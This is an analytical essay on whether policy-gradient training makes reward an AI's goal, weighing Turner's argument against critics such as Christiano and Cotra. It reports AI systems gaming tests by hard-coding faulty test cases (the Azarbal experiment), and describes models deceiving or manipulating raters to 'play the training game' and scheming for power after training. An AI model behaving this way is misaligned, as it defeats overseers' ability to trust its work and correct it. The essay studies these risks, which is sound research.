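Part of this question is easier to study in language models that reason in writing before they answer, because researchers can read some of the steps that led to the rewarded answer. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tried to produce a model that games its tests by training it only on answers that don't game them.

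The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. One problem was to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test required the answer 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. To pass every test, the model had to hard-code the wrong answer for that input. The researchers call this a hack, and it is a form of specification gaming.

The procedure had three steps:

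1. The model wrote solutions under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the problem) that told it to pass the tests even by special-casing, because otherwise it wouldn't be rewarded. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. The researchers removed the hacks. They sampled ten solutions per problem to find honest ones, filtered these with a second language model as judge, and checked the results by hand, which caught two or three hacks the judge had missed. That left 146 examples.
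3. They trained the model on those examples with the system prompt deleted, so that it learned to produce the same reasoning and the same honest programs without the instruction that had prompted them.

The resulting model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers trained on honest solutions but left the system prompt in place, hacking fell. Training on honest solutions with the prompt deleted produced nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks with the prompt included.

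The researchers attribute the effect to the reasoning. In one training example for the smallest-number problem, the model considers writing a conditional to get around the wrong test, then returns the correct minimum. The model mentions the tests in half the reasoning traces, says it intends to pass them in 32%, and identifies one as incorrect in 20%. But when Azarbal drew ten traces at random, she judged seven innocent, two suspicious and one borderline.

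Another possible cause is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output through patterns that seem unrelated to it. This works best when the two models share an origin, so Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had both hacked a lot before this training. In every model, though, deleting the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. They conclude that subliminal learning can't fully explain the result, though it may add to the effect in GPT-4o-mini.

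The factor 1 − π could plausibly explain these results. With the system prompt in place, the model is already likely to reason about how to pass the tests, so training on that reasoning changes little. Without the prompt, that reasoning is unlikely, so the update towards it is larger. A model that already hacks most of the time is unlikely to write the honest program at the end, so training should push it mainly towards honesty. One reader of the post proposed a similar explanation and cited the falls in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini as support.

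In a retrospective note on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Turner counts the experiment as a success for his view that the trained policy depends on which intermediate computations get rewarded as well as on which outputs do. He says this view led him to suggest that perfect labels might still go wrong, although he admits his prediction was not precise. Other readers objected that researchers had produced bad behaviour from perfect labels before. When someone answered that the earlier cases all involved a shift between training and testing conditions, the reply was that this experiment does too, since the researchers filtered out the hacks in training but not in the evaluation.

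The experiment shows that filtering for good answers is not enough to fix what a model learns. It is less clear that it shows reasoning being reinforced apart from outcomes, because the researchers trained the model directly on the written reasoning, and the update treats each word of it as an action like any other. Training on the programs alone, with the reasoning removed, would show whether the extra hacking disappears. Several readers asked for this test and Azarbal agreed it would be valuable, but the post doesn't include it. The results also come from one kind of programming problem and a multiple-choice version of it.

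The training was also supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. Every token of every selected example had the same coefficient of 1, and filtering removed the hacks from the data. A policy-gradient method with a baseline would have kept them and given them negative multipliers. If reasoning about the tests leads to hacks more often than other reasoning does, a perfect grader would then tend to make that reasoning *less* likely, whereas training on the filtered data could only make it more likely. Reinforcement learning also doesn't normally delete the prompt between sampling and training. Azarbal and colleagues say that their mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack. They worry more generally that any training which leads a model to reason more about hacking might increase hacking, however good the grader is at catching it.

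Training that reinforces a line of written reasoning may not reinforce the computations that produced it. In a comment on Turner's retrospective, under the title *RL generalization is controlled by why the policy took an action*, a reader accepts that rewarding an answer makes the reasoning written before it more likely. The reader argues that the same claim about internal computations is weaker, because the gradient points towards whatever change most easily makes the same tokens more probable, and that change may involve a different computation from the one that produced them. The bystander in the one-layer policy is an example. The reader still thinks the claim about internal computations is probably true to a large extent, but the experiment tested only the claim about written reasoning.

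## Why the update rule does not by itself make reward the goal

Turner's essay mixes points about the update rule with forecasts about what training will produce. The two are easier to judge separately, so the argument below goes one step at a time, with a label on each step.

1. In a policy-gradient update, the reward is a number that multiplies the log-probability gradient of the actions the policy took. *(Mathematics.)*
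2. That number changes the policy's parameters and affects the policy in no other way. *(Mathematics, provided the policy doesn't also receive its reward as an input.)*
3. The update tends to make better-rewarded actions more probable, whatever the computations behind them are about. *(Mathematics.)*
4. Several different goals, and some dispositions too simple to call goals, would produce the same rewarded actions during training. *(A fact about the training environment, which researchers can check.)*
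5. So a policy can learn from reward, and earn a great deal of it, without having reward as its goal. *(Logic.)*
6. Early in training, the computations that lead to reward are mostly about the task and not about reward. *(Prediction about learning.)*
7. Updates keep strengthening those computations, and a capable agent will avoid experiences that would replace them with a desire for reward. *(Prediction about learning.)*
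8. So trained systems will not come to care about reward above everything else. *(Prediction, no safer than the two before it.)*

The argument is sound up to and including step 5, which is Turner's definitional claim. The last three steps are his prediction, and they need evidence beyond the update rule itself. Some of the arguments Turner offers support the definitional claim well but the prediction only weakly.

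### A new name and a reward button

Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". "The robot gets rewards for tidying, so it will want rewards" sounds natural, but "The robot gets its cognition updated for tidying, so it will want its cognition updated" seems to need an argument. The new name helps catch inferences that rely on the everyday meaning of "reward", but it isn't evidence about what robots will want. Calling food "metabolic substrate" would make hunger sound odd too, but people would still get hungry. The new name can also mislead, because it leaves out that training tends to raise expected reward.

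Turner then imagines that the tidying robot learns what the supervisor's button does. The robot could press the button itself, but Turner asks why it would. Past updates strengthened its computations about rubbish, so its decision depends on rubbish. Pressing the button would only make it more inclined to press buttons, and a robot that foresaw this would expect to tidy less afterwards.

This explains why a robot that already cares about rubbish would go on caring about it, but not how it came to care about rubbish. A robot that already cared about reward would have an equally good reason to press the button. Turner also concedes that if the robot accidentally pressed the button early in training, it would become more likely to press it again. He proposes keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effects of pressing it. So even on his account, the outcome depends partly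 on the order in which the robot learns things.

In his exchange with Christiano, Turner gave another version of the argument. An agent has earned rewards of 1 by getting raspberries and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent foresees that getting the blueberry would turn it into a blueberry-seeker, it can stay out of the maze, and training cannot update on an experience the agent never has. The mathematics supports him here. For a policy with one logit per option, the average gradient on the blueberry's logit equals the probability of choosing the blueberry times the gap between its reward and the policy's average reward. That gradient is about 0.98 if the agent picks the blueberry 1% of the time, but only about 0.0001 if it picks it one time in a million.

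One reader thought Turner had imagined a bizarre agent, since anything able to predict the effect of an update could also predict the larger reward and would pursue it. That follows only if the agent chooses by predicted reward, which is the point in dispute. Another reader raised a stronger objection. As that reader understood *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an agent that wants to keep its love of raspberries would collect the blueberry, because earning high reward protects its existing goal from change. Foresight could therefore lead an agent to seek reward as easily as to avoid it.

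### The blue wall

One objection is that a robot being trained to tidy might think, early on, "putting this away will lead to reward", and that training would then reinforce the thought along with the action. Turner replied in 2022 that a robot tidying in a blue room could just as well think "putting this away will lead to the wall being blue" and end up caring about blue walls. He saw no reason to consider either possibility.

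Turner's blue-wall comparison is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that rewards automatically create thoughts about reward. But it doesn't explain which thoughts training would favour, because the wall is blue whether or not the robot succeeds. With a baseline, training therefore doesn't strengthen a blue-wall detector on balance, just as it didn't strengthen the maze feature that was active beside both exits and walls. It does strengthen an accurate prediction of reward, which is active only when the robot succeeds. The comparison would work if the wall turned blue whenever rubbish landed in the bin. Turner has since withdrawn this answer for language models, because of what they learn in pretraining.

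### Evolution and people

A common argument for expecting reward optimizers is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that the same argument would give the wrong conclusion about evolution, which selected for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how many copies of its genes an organism passes on through its own offspring and its relatives') but didn't produce organisms that try to maximize it.

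Human evolution shows that selecting for something does not always produce a desire for it, but it is a weaker guide to what usually happens. Christiano thinks people do have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and that further selection would strengthen it. Our ancestors also had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so evolution could hardly have made them want it as such, whereas a modern language model has been trained on a lot of text about reward.

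Turner also draws on human learning. People learn partly by reinforcement within their lifetimes, yet they come to care about dogs and friends, not mainly about signals in their brains. Christiano replied that human brains do much besides reinforcement learning. He doubts that such learning explains people's fear of death or their hopes for their children.

In a separate exchange, Christiano called the fact that people care about the world "incredibly weak" evidence for Turner's view. Evolution favoured creatures that acted effectively on the world, so it might well have given people goals in the world even if reinforcement learning alone usually produced a desire for reward. Christiano used 80% as an illustrative figure for the chance of this. At that figure, observing that people care about the world can multiply the odds of Turner's view by at most 1/0.8, or 1.25. Turner put the chance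 at about 20%, which allows a factor of up to 5. For someone who began at even odds, the evidence would raise the probability of Turner's view to at most 56% using Christiano's figure and 83% using Turner's.

Turner bases his low figure on a thought experiment about an ancestor who cares only about the good feelings that come from eating, sex or watching a child being born. This ancestor would mostly act like someone who cared about the food, the partner and the child, so there would have been little evolutionary pressure favoring one over the other. When another commenter asked whether this ancestor would die for their children, Turner conceded that they probably wouldn't, and he counted this as a modest point against his argument.

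Turner makes a larger concession in a footnote to his essay. He thinks that most people, offered either pizza without the pleasure of eating it or the pleasure without the pizza, would take the pleasure unless they were really hungry. He doesn't equate pleasure with the brain's learning signal, but this choice is close to the one he uses to define a reward optimizer, and if his guess is right, most people would choose as a reward optimizer would. The human case doesn't support either side much.

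### The only red object

Turner has a better answer to the argument from selection, and it needs no biology. Suppose an agent in a maze gets a reward of 1 if and only if it reaches the goal square, which is always the only red object in the maze. Selecting for reward then selects equally hard for reaching the goal square and for reaching red things. Agents with any of these three aims would behave identically throughout training, although other mazes would separate them:

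| Maze | Agent pursuing reward | Agent pursuing the goal square | Agent pursuing red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the goal square is red and pays 1 | Goal square | Goal square | Goal square |
| The goal square is green and pays 1; a red mug pays nothing | Goal square | Goal square | Mug |
| The goal square is red and pays nothing; a lever pays 1 | Lever | Goal square | Goal square |

The evidence from training doesn't identify a single goal, a problem known as identifiability. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this problem by comparing a true goal, which the designer rewards, with a proxy goal that usually leads to the same behaviour. A training level is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy in that level is also optimal for the true goal. Such levels never provide a training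 signal against pursuing the proxy optimally.

Adding a few levels that do distinguish the goals may not be enough. Suppose an agent can score between 0 and 1 in each level, and training stops once the policy's average score is within 0.01 of the best possible. If only 1% of the levels distinguish the goals, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.01, so training might stop there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which means that training could produce such a policy. They state that they do not model which policies networks tend to learn.

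Under this definition, every level is non-distinguishing if the proxy is reward itself, because a policy that does everything it can to get the reward assigned in training is trivially optimal for that reward. A designer can train an agent out of pursuing red by painting the goal square green, but she can't train it out of pursuing reward this way, because she would have to give it less reward for getting more of it. Training can still penalize a reward-seeking agent, but only for predicting reward badly.

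### An agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any reward. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the 100,000 generated training levels, so the reward did not distinguish between the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

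Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a baseline that chose randomly among three rightward moves. Without that baseline, the agent's score could have been mistaken for some interest in coins. Armstrong and colleagues thought the difference could plausibly come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, they saw the agent jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it.

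Langosco and colleagues also made the end wall permeable to test what the agent was pursuing instead. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. The policy had learned to go right, but PPO's value function, also called the critic, had learned to value the wall, even though the two shared much of one network and learned from the same coins. Across 950 images, the critic gave high values at the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. When the wall was permeable, it gave the highest value just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training.

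This result is clear evidence for the definitional claim, because a policy-gradient method trained an agent that earned plenty of reward but then ran past the coin and missed the reward when the coin was moved. It is much weaker evidence for Turner's prediction, since nothing suggests that this small network, trained on the pixels of one game, had any concept of a training process or a score that it might have pursued instead.

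The remedy fits Turner's argument less well. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became far more likely to go for it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. When more varied training breaks the link between a proxy and reward, the proxy tends to lose influence. This can take a lot of variety, though. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, agents kept using the location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

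### Neutral between goals

The update does not favor one computation over another when both are equally active and equally trainable. This means reinforcement learning does not produce reward optimizers by definition, but it gives no reason to expect that a trained system won't be one.

Turner adds that reward usually has many correlates, any of which training might reinforce equally. Their number is evidence against reward becoming the goal only if a network is about equally likely to settle on each candidate. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Colour and shape had been equally good guides in training, yet the agent chose the yellow gem 89% of the time in 102 trials. Networks can strongly favour one goal over another that training reinforces equally, and we can't tell from the update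 formula whether they favour reward.

The update rule also stops being neutral between a model that pursues the task and one that pursues reward when the two goals call for different actions. A competent reward-seeker then scores higher, which is Christiano's main reason for expecting training to produce one.

### Agents that plan

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, thinks Turner leaves out the most important systems by restricting his argument to model-free methods. His main example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which searches through continuations before each move and uses a network to estimate how good the resulting positions are. Its reward depends only on who wins, and Gwern points out that such programs will sacrifice pieces or territory when ahead to make the win safer, and take big risks when behind. As the search gets deeper, it reaches the ends of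 games, and real results replace the network's estimates. He concludes that the system as a whole optimizes reward and that the network only reduces how much it has to search.

Turner disagrees even about AlphaZero. He argues that most of its strength comes from the learned estimates, not from searching directly over rewards, and that those estimates might track something that used to go along with reward, such as capturing pieces. *Reward Function Design* makes a similar point about agents that pair a policy with a critic. Their plans generally depend on the critic's predictions, but the critic only approximates the reward function, and the approximation can fail in unfamiliar situations. For example, a planner that relied on the CoinRun critic would have gone to the wall and stayed there.

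How far a planner optimizes reward therefore depends on how much it relies on outcomes it can score correctly and how much on learned estimates. Gwern is right that a planner with unlimited search in a board game optimizes reward. Few tasks outside games let a planner search to a certain result, so learned estimates will usually matter. But if those estimates are good, a planner that maximizes predicted reward is still a reward optimizer for most practical purposes, so Turner was right to limit the essay's scope.

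Gwern's other example is harder for Turner to set aside because it uses REINFORCE. Pulling the left of two levers earns a reward of 1, and pulling the right earns nothing. A simple network with no input learns to pull the left lever and, like the three-logit policy, keeps doing so if someone swaps the rewards after training. But suppose the network is recurrent, so it carries information from one step to the next, and receives its past rewards as an input. If the rewards swap from time to time during training, REINFORCE can produce a policy that tracks reward. After training, when its parameters no longer change, the network might respond to a swap by pulling the wrong lever five times and then switching to the other.

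This shows that Turner's prediction can't follow from the choice of training algorithm alone. But the example gets its result because the policy receives its past rewards as input and has no other clue to the right lever. Many policies train without that input. The example also can't distinguish wanting reward from wanting to do the task, because the task is to pull the rewarded lever. Gwern notes that a one-line rule could replace the trained network by repeating the last choice while past rewards are high and switching otherwise. Following reward in this way needn't involve planning.

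### Reward as evidence

Everyone so far has assumed that reward can be a goal only if the agent wants the signal itself. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, rejects that assumption for human and animal minds. He starts from a puzzle about what reward corresponds to in us. It should be both a simple innate signal that drives learning and what we are ultimately trying to achieve. If it is only an innate signal, like the one sugary food triggers, then love and science are just ways of getting more of that signal. If it is the achievement of sophisticated goals, such as proving a theorem, we need to explain how people learned those goals, and that learning would seem to need a target of its own.

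De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and that the mind tries to maximize this quantity rather than the signals themselves. He compares this with sight, where signals from the retina help us judge how far away an object is, but our judgement is about the distance, not the signals. In his formal model, an unknown parameter θ determines how much basic value each step brings. The agent assigns probabilities to the possible values of θ and revises them by Bayes's rule after each signal.

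Such an agent has no reason to press its own reward button. Suppose a robot is unsure whether tidying has basic value, and believes that a signal of 1 after tidying is four times as likely if tidying has basic value as if it doesn't. Receiving the 1 multiplies the robot's odds that tidying has basic value by four. If the robot pressed the button itself, it would receive a 1 whether or not tidying had basic value, so the signal would not be evidence and the odds would not change. De Font-Reaulx likens a manufactured signal to an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its source.

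De Font-Reaulx and Turner agree that the reward signal need not be the agent's target, but they give it different roles. Turner holds that reward changes the network, and that what the network comes to pursue is a separate question. De Font-Reaulx's agent has a fixed target from the start and treats the signal as information about that target. REINFORCE, by contrast, doesn't discount misleading rewards, so a robot that falls on its own reward button becomes more likely to fall on it again.

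In his appendix, he acknowledges a similar weakness in temporal-difference learning, a method that corrects predictions of value by comparing them with what happens next. Under suitable conditions, the method still finds the true values if the signal is noisy, but not if it is systematically wrong, as when healthy eating has value but sugar produces the signal. Resistance to the button therefore depends on reasoning about where signals come from. Someone would have to build that reasoning into an agent, or show that training produces it.

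## The reply that reward-seeking circuits would be reinforced most reliably

A policy-gradient update does not depend on what a computation is about, so a computation about reward will be strengthened more than its rivals only if it is active when rewards arrive and leads to more of them than its rivals do. Turner's critics think both conditions are likely to hold. Their premises are that the network already contains computations that represent reward, or at least the grader that assigns it, when reinforcement learning begins, and that acting on those computations earns more reward than simply doing the task, or earns it in more kinds of situation.

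The reply accepts what Turner says about the update rule and disputes only his prediction.

### What a model knows before its first reward

In 2022 Turner, writing as TurnTrout, rejected the premise about existing computations. His reason was a model of learning, which he said he held weakly, in which an AI develops computations about reward only after others, such as those for putting rubbish away. The tidying robot starts with random parameters, so at first nothing in its network represents the supervisor's button. The first rewards strengthen whatever leads to tidying, because there is not yet a wish for the supervisor to press the button that they could strengthen. By the time the robot can work out what the button does, it already cares about rubbish. Turner therefore expected an agent to settle on some past correlate of reward before it could settle on reward.

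His follow-up, also as TurnTrout, restates the argument that reward-seeking probably has to start early in reinforcement learning to become a system's main goal, but that the system knows nothing about reward at that point. The argument suits people quite well, since they come to value friends and hobbies long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. The second premise fails for language models, which have read about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before reinforcement learning starts, so Turner no longer endorses the argument. He says that in 2022 he didn't yet understand language models deeply and was most comfortable thinking about a robot that someone trains with a "+1 reward" button. In the original essay, he did acknowledge that pretraining would change the starting point in a way he hadn't analysed.

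The failure of the ordering argument for language models gives the critics only limited support, because a model can have a concept of reward without acting on it. A pretrained model also has concepts of blue walls, raspberries and what the user wants. If a model already tends to do what people ask, perhaps because its developers first trained it to imitate helpful answers, that tendency has a head start over any tendency to seek reward, like the rubbish path in the two-layer policy.

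Turner now considers direct reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, for three reasons. First, models already know what reward is, so reinforcement learning can strengthen whatever inclination they have to seek it. Second, pretraining text contains a stereotype that clever AIs always try to get reward, and a model that comes to see itself as a clever AI may act it out. Turner calls this self-fulfilling misalignment. Third, he now thinks language models are much easier to steer than he expected, so a developer who wanted a reward optimizer could probably make one. The developer could tell the model to prioritize reward, or could prompt a model to do its tasks for the sake of the reward number and then train it on the results, perhaps with that instruction deleted. The second method resembles what Azarbal and colleagues did with their prompt about passing tests.

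Only the reason about the concept of reward directly supports the critics' reply. The possibility of building a reward optimizer on purpose is little evidence of what ordinary training produces, and Turner's remaining prediction excludes models that someone told or trained to maximize reward. A model that acts out a stereotype is imitating what it has read, and might do so even if reward-seeking never earned it extra reward. Researchers could separate the effect of the concept from that of the stereotype by using a model that knew what reward was but had never read that AIs want it.

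### Where the task and the reward come apart

Christiano argued for the other premise in his comments on the 2022 essay. A system with a sophisticated understanding of the world could follow a rule like "choose the action I expect to lead to reward" or a rule like "try to complete the task". The first rule earns more reward whenever the two pick different actions, provided the system's expectations are accurate. Christiano therefore usually expects gradient descent to select the first rule over time. He added that the argument applies equally well to small fragments of a policy.

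Suppose that in five of 100 programming problems, a faulty test rejects the correct program. A model that always writes the correct program earns a total reward of 95, while a model that works out what the tests will accept, and writes that, earns 100. Both earn the same reward on the other 95 problems. If a model tries each faulty problem many times, a baseline gives the attempts that match the faulty test a positive multiplier and the correct ones a negative one.

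Christiano called the higher score a "strong prima facie and mechanistic explanation" of why training would find the reward rule. Turner replied that this wasn't mechanistic as he used the word, because it gave a reason to expect the outcome without tracing the causal chain that would produce it.

Turner's example of value iteration shows why he cares about the difference. This method keeps a table of each state's value and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. Under suitable conditions, it provably arrives at the best policy. If a drug on the other side of the world brought enormous reward, the value would spread back through the table until the learner set off to get it. Real learners don't meet those conditions. Turner says an AI that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself, and an agent that never tries the drug gets no update towards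 it.

This is a good answer to the claim that a theorem guarantees agents will find their reward buttons. It is a weaker answer to Christiano, whose argument needs only ordinary cases where the reward doesn't match the task. A model that writes 64 programs for a problem with a faulty test may well write one that special-cases the test, even if it isn't trying to explore.

Christiano's argument has a different gap. An update on the faulty problems strengthens whatever produced the special-casing, which might be a simple habit of matching the tests. If the grader is a person who likes compliments, a habit of flattery will work as well as predicting reward. Predicting reward has an advantage only when the disagreements are too varied for a manageable set of habits to cover.

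Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), describes training in which they might be that varied. A fictional company, Magma, trains a model, Alex, by reinforcement learning on human ratings and other measures of performance, across tasks that include programming, writing novels and forecasting. Alex comes to understand that it is a machine-learning model, how Magma trains it and how the people at Magma think. Cotra calls this situational awareness. Because people systematically misjudge some things, Alex will often get a better rating by deceiving them. Cotra concludes that training would push Alex to "play the training game", that is, to appear safe and helpful at all times while manipulating people when that brings more reward.

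Readers disagreed with Cotra about how strong this push would be. One argued that a model with reliable ways of pleasing its raters would gain very little from valuing reward itself, unless the trainers did something strange, such as announcing an "opposite day" on which the reward function rewarded making people sad. Cotra replied that in basically every complex episode a model could do slightly better by thinking about the reward and being a little less than forthright. It might play to a rater's political biases, for example, or cover up a small flaw in its work. If she is right, doing the task as intended earns slightly less than the highest possible reward in nearly all of the 100 problems, rather than in only five. This seems plausible when hurried human raters judge long pieces of work, but much less so when a checker compares a number with the correct answer.

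In the comments, Cotra called playing the training game a filter that many kinds of mind could pass, and she doesn't claim that Alex would want reward for its own sake. A mind that cared only about making paperclips in the very long run, for example, might collect reward in the meantime. A commenter asked why neuroscientists don't stimulate their own brains' reward circuits, since they know that doing so brings more reward. But a neuroscientist who never tries the electrode gets no reinforcement for using it, whereas Alex would stumble on small deceptions in the ordinary course of its work.

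The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* distinguishes models that want reward on the current episode as an end in itself from schemers, which seek reward during training to gain power later. It also considers models with mixed motives, such as one that is trained to collect gold coins and comes to want both reward and gold things in general. Some episodes contain gold cupcakes, which earn no reward. Training will plausibly weaken the model's desire for gold over time, because that desire, unlike the desire for reward, sometimes leads it to choose cupcakes over reward.

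Carlsmith's example shows how training can gradually remove a goal that only roughly matches the reward. It doesn't show that a desire for reward will replace that goal, since a model that wanted gold coins in particular would avoid the cupcakes just as well. More varied training similarly led the CoinRun agent to pursue the coin, with no sign that it had begun to care about reward. Carlsmith regards mixed motives as a fairly plausible result. How far training narrows them depends partly on how strongly it pushes a model to earn the last bit of reward.

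### Fifty tasks

Reward-seeking might also get more reinforcement overall without ever earning more on a single task, because it could apply to all of them. Turner himself wrote in 2022 that if an agent learns to solve mazes, write sonnets and do many other tasks, every task might reinforce its thoughts about reward, while each task-specific structure gets reinforcement only in its own narrow setting. In *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Alex Mallen of the AI safety organization Redwood Research gives a similar reason for expecting a single goal that applies everywhere, which is that rewards reinforce widely applicable patterns of thought in more circumstances.

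The one-layer policy shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the policy faces 50 tasks, each with two actions, one earning a reward of 1 and the other 0. Each task has its own feature, which is active only on that task and pushes towards the rewarded action. A shared feature is active on all 50 tasks and pushes towards whichever action the network predicts will earn the reward. For now, suppose these predictions are always correct. All the weights start at 0, and each training step averages the updates from one rewarded attempt at every task.

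With a learning rate of 0.3, the first step adds 0.15 to the weight of the shared feature and only 0.003 to the weight of each task feature. The ratio stays at 50 to 1 as training continues. By the time the policy chooses the right action 99% of the time, the shared feature has a weight of 4.51 and each task feature a weight of 0.09, so the policy's choices depend almost entirely on predicted reward. If the network predicts that an action will earn reward but no task feature is active, the policy still chooses that action 98.9% of the time. With only a task feature active, it chooses the right action 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

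The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the predictions are always correct. Suppose the shared feature indicates only that someone is grading the task, not which action will earn the reward. If the right action is "left" on 25 tasks and "right" on the other 25, the two groups push the feature's weight in opposite directions, so it stays at 0, while the weight of every task feature grows to 4.60.

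To be useful on every task, the shared feature has to indicate the right action, and the network can't derive that from the concept of reward alone. For example, to predict which of two sonnets will get a higher rating, it has to judge sonnets. So most of the learning still happens one task at a time. Only the final step, from "this action will earn reward" to taking the action, is reinforced by all 50 tasks.

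That final step could still matter a good deal. On a 51st task, a policy that already acts on its predictions of reward only has to learn what earns reward. In the two-layer policy, a strong connection from a hidden unit to the action also made the connections into that unit grow faster. Breadth could therefore give reward-seeking its greatest advantage on unfamiliar tasks.

But a language model has other computations that apply just as widely. Most prompts contain a request, so a feature that promotes whatever the user seems to have asked for could also be active on all 50 tasks. The table adds such a feature to the example, again on the assumption that it always leads to the right action.

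| Shared features | Final weight of each task feature | Final weight of each shared feature | Chance of the right action from one shared feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward | 0.09 | 4.51 | 98.9% |
| Only "someone is grading this" | 4.60 | 0 | 50% |
| Predicted reward and the user's request | 0.05 | 2.27 | 91% |

In the last row, breadth strengthens obedience to the user as much as reward-seeking. The breadth argument is a good reason to doubt that a model trained on many tasks will end up with 50 separate drives, but not to expect that the one general drive will be for reward. Turner made a similar point in the essay, calling wanting reward only one of the values that could lead an agent to do the rewarded activities.

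### What predicting reward costs

When the grader is accurate, thinking about it may not help. Suppose a model has to find a bug in a program. It must find the bug before it can predict that reporting it will earn the reward, and by then the prediction doesn't change what the model should write. Thinking about the grader also uses tokens that the model could have spent on the program, and it may do harm, for example if the model suspects a trick in a test that has none and abandons the right answer.

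In the programming example, suppose that thinking about the grader makes the model fail 2% of the problems it would otherwise have got right, but lets it collect the reward on every problem with a faulty test. If five tests in 100 are faulty, the reward-seeking model earns 98.1 on average and the task-directed model earns 95. If only one is faulty, the reward-seeking model earns 98.0 and the task-directed model earns 99. The two earn the same amount at just under two faulty tests in 100. Christiano's argument therefore holds for the first training run but not the second, although both use the same update rule.

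A reward-seeking model could also lose reward by slacking off if it wrongly believes that its training is over, as Mallen points out. A model that simply wants to do the task well avoids this problem. Mallen suggests that training might favour models that always act as though they were still in training, however strong the evidence against it. But he thinks this pressure could be weak, because it depends on models being fooled during training.

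Mallen notes that a model can seek reward without working out how to get the most from every action, because it can store most of that reasoning and behave as though it wanted a high score. A programming model might always look for the tests before it starts writing, without reasoning about why. This weakens the objection that seeking reward takes too much reasoning, but it also makes the resulting model less like a reward optimizer. If the grader stops running the tests and starts counting comments, a model that reasons about its grader will add comments as soon as it learns of the change, while a model with a stored habit will keep looking for tests.

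### Goals very close to reward

Turner's older reply was that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. This applies only to things that are present whenever there is reward and absent whenever there isn't. Many things meet that condition on one task with a perfect grader, but far fewer do across 50 tasks with imperfect graders. Putting rubbish in the bin earns no reward when the task is to write a sonnet, and a correct program earns none when a faulty test rejects it. A long list of separate achievements would still qualify if it included the graders' mistakes, as would a few simple things very close to reward, such as the score or the grader's approval. Broad training with flawed graders therefore supports the critics' argument by ruling out many of the alternatives to reward.

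This reply doesn't rule out all other motives. In a piece for Redwood Research, Mallen describes a family of motives he calls fitness-seeking, in which a model pursues either its own selection by the training process or something that leads directly to it. Wanting reward is one of these motives, and he argues that the reasons for expecting it apply about equally well to the others.

One alternative is to care about the return on each action, which is the total reward from that action onwards, with later rewards usually counting for less:

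Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly later rewards lose importance. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for picking up a crisp packet and 1 for putting it in the bin, and γ is 1. The total reward for the episode is 2, but once the robot is holding the packet, the return for its next action is 1. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode. With no discounting, the return for every action then equals the reward for the whole episode, so training can't distinguish a model whose goal is return from one whose goal is reward.

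A model might instead seek influence after training. Such a model tries to be the one the company deploys, and it will give up reward if that improves its chances. Mallen describes an "honest test" that could distinguish it from a reward-seeker. The developers truthfully offer the model full control over its own training process in a sealed environment. In theory, a reward-seeker would set its reward to the maximum, even though it knows that the developers may then decide not to deploy it. A model that seeks influence would behave well to protect its chances of deployment.

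That model would not be a reward optimizer, though it might have studied its grader throughout training. Turner's prediction could therefore be correct even if much of what worries his critics also happened. Cotra's argument supports the same conclusion, since models with almost any long-term goal could play the training game she describes.

Some training methods might even favour influence over reward. Suppose a gamble gives a reward of 100 one time in fifty, and a safe action always gives a reward of 1. The gamble's average reward is 2, so a reward maximizer would take it. But if the method limits the size of each update so strictly that a reward of 100 has no more effect than a reward of 1, training will strengthen the safe action far more. Mallen gives this kind of limit as a reason why a model that directly sought future influence might do better than one that sought reward. He grants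 that training might instead produce a model that still seeks reward but gives little extra weight to very large amounts of it.

A model could also begin by seeking reward as a means to another goal and come to value it for its own sake. A schemer has to keep in mind that it seeks reward only to serve a later goal. Mallen suggests that if it never uses that thought during training, the thought may fade and leave a model that simply wants reward or influence. A commenter on Turner's 2022 essay similarly argued that if everyone agrees reward is likely to become a strong instrumental value, it is also a plausible final value, unless the two kinds of value arise in very different ways.

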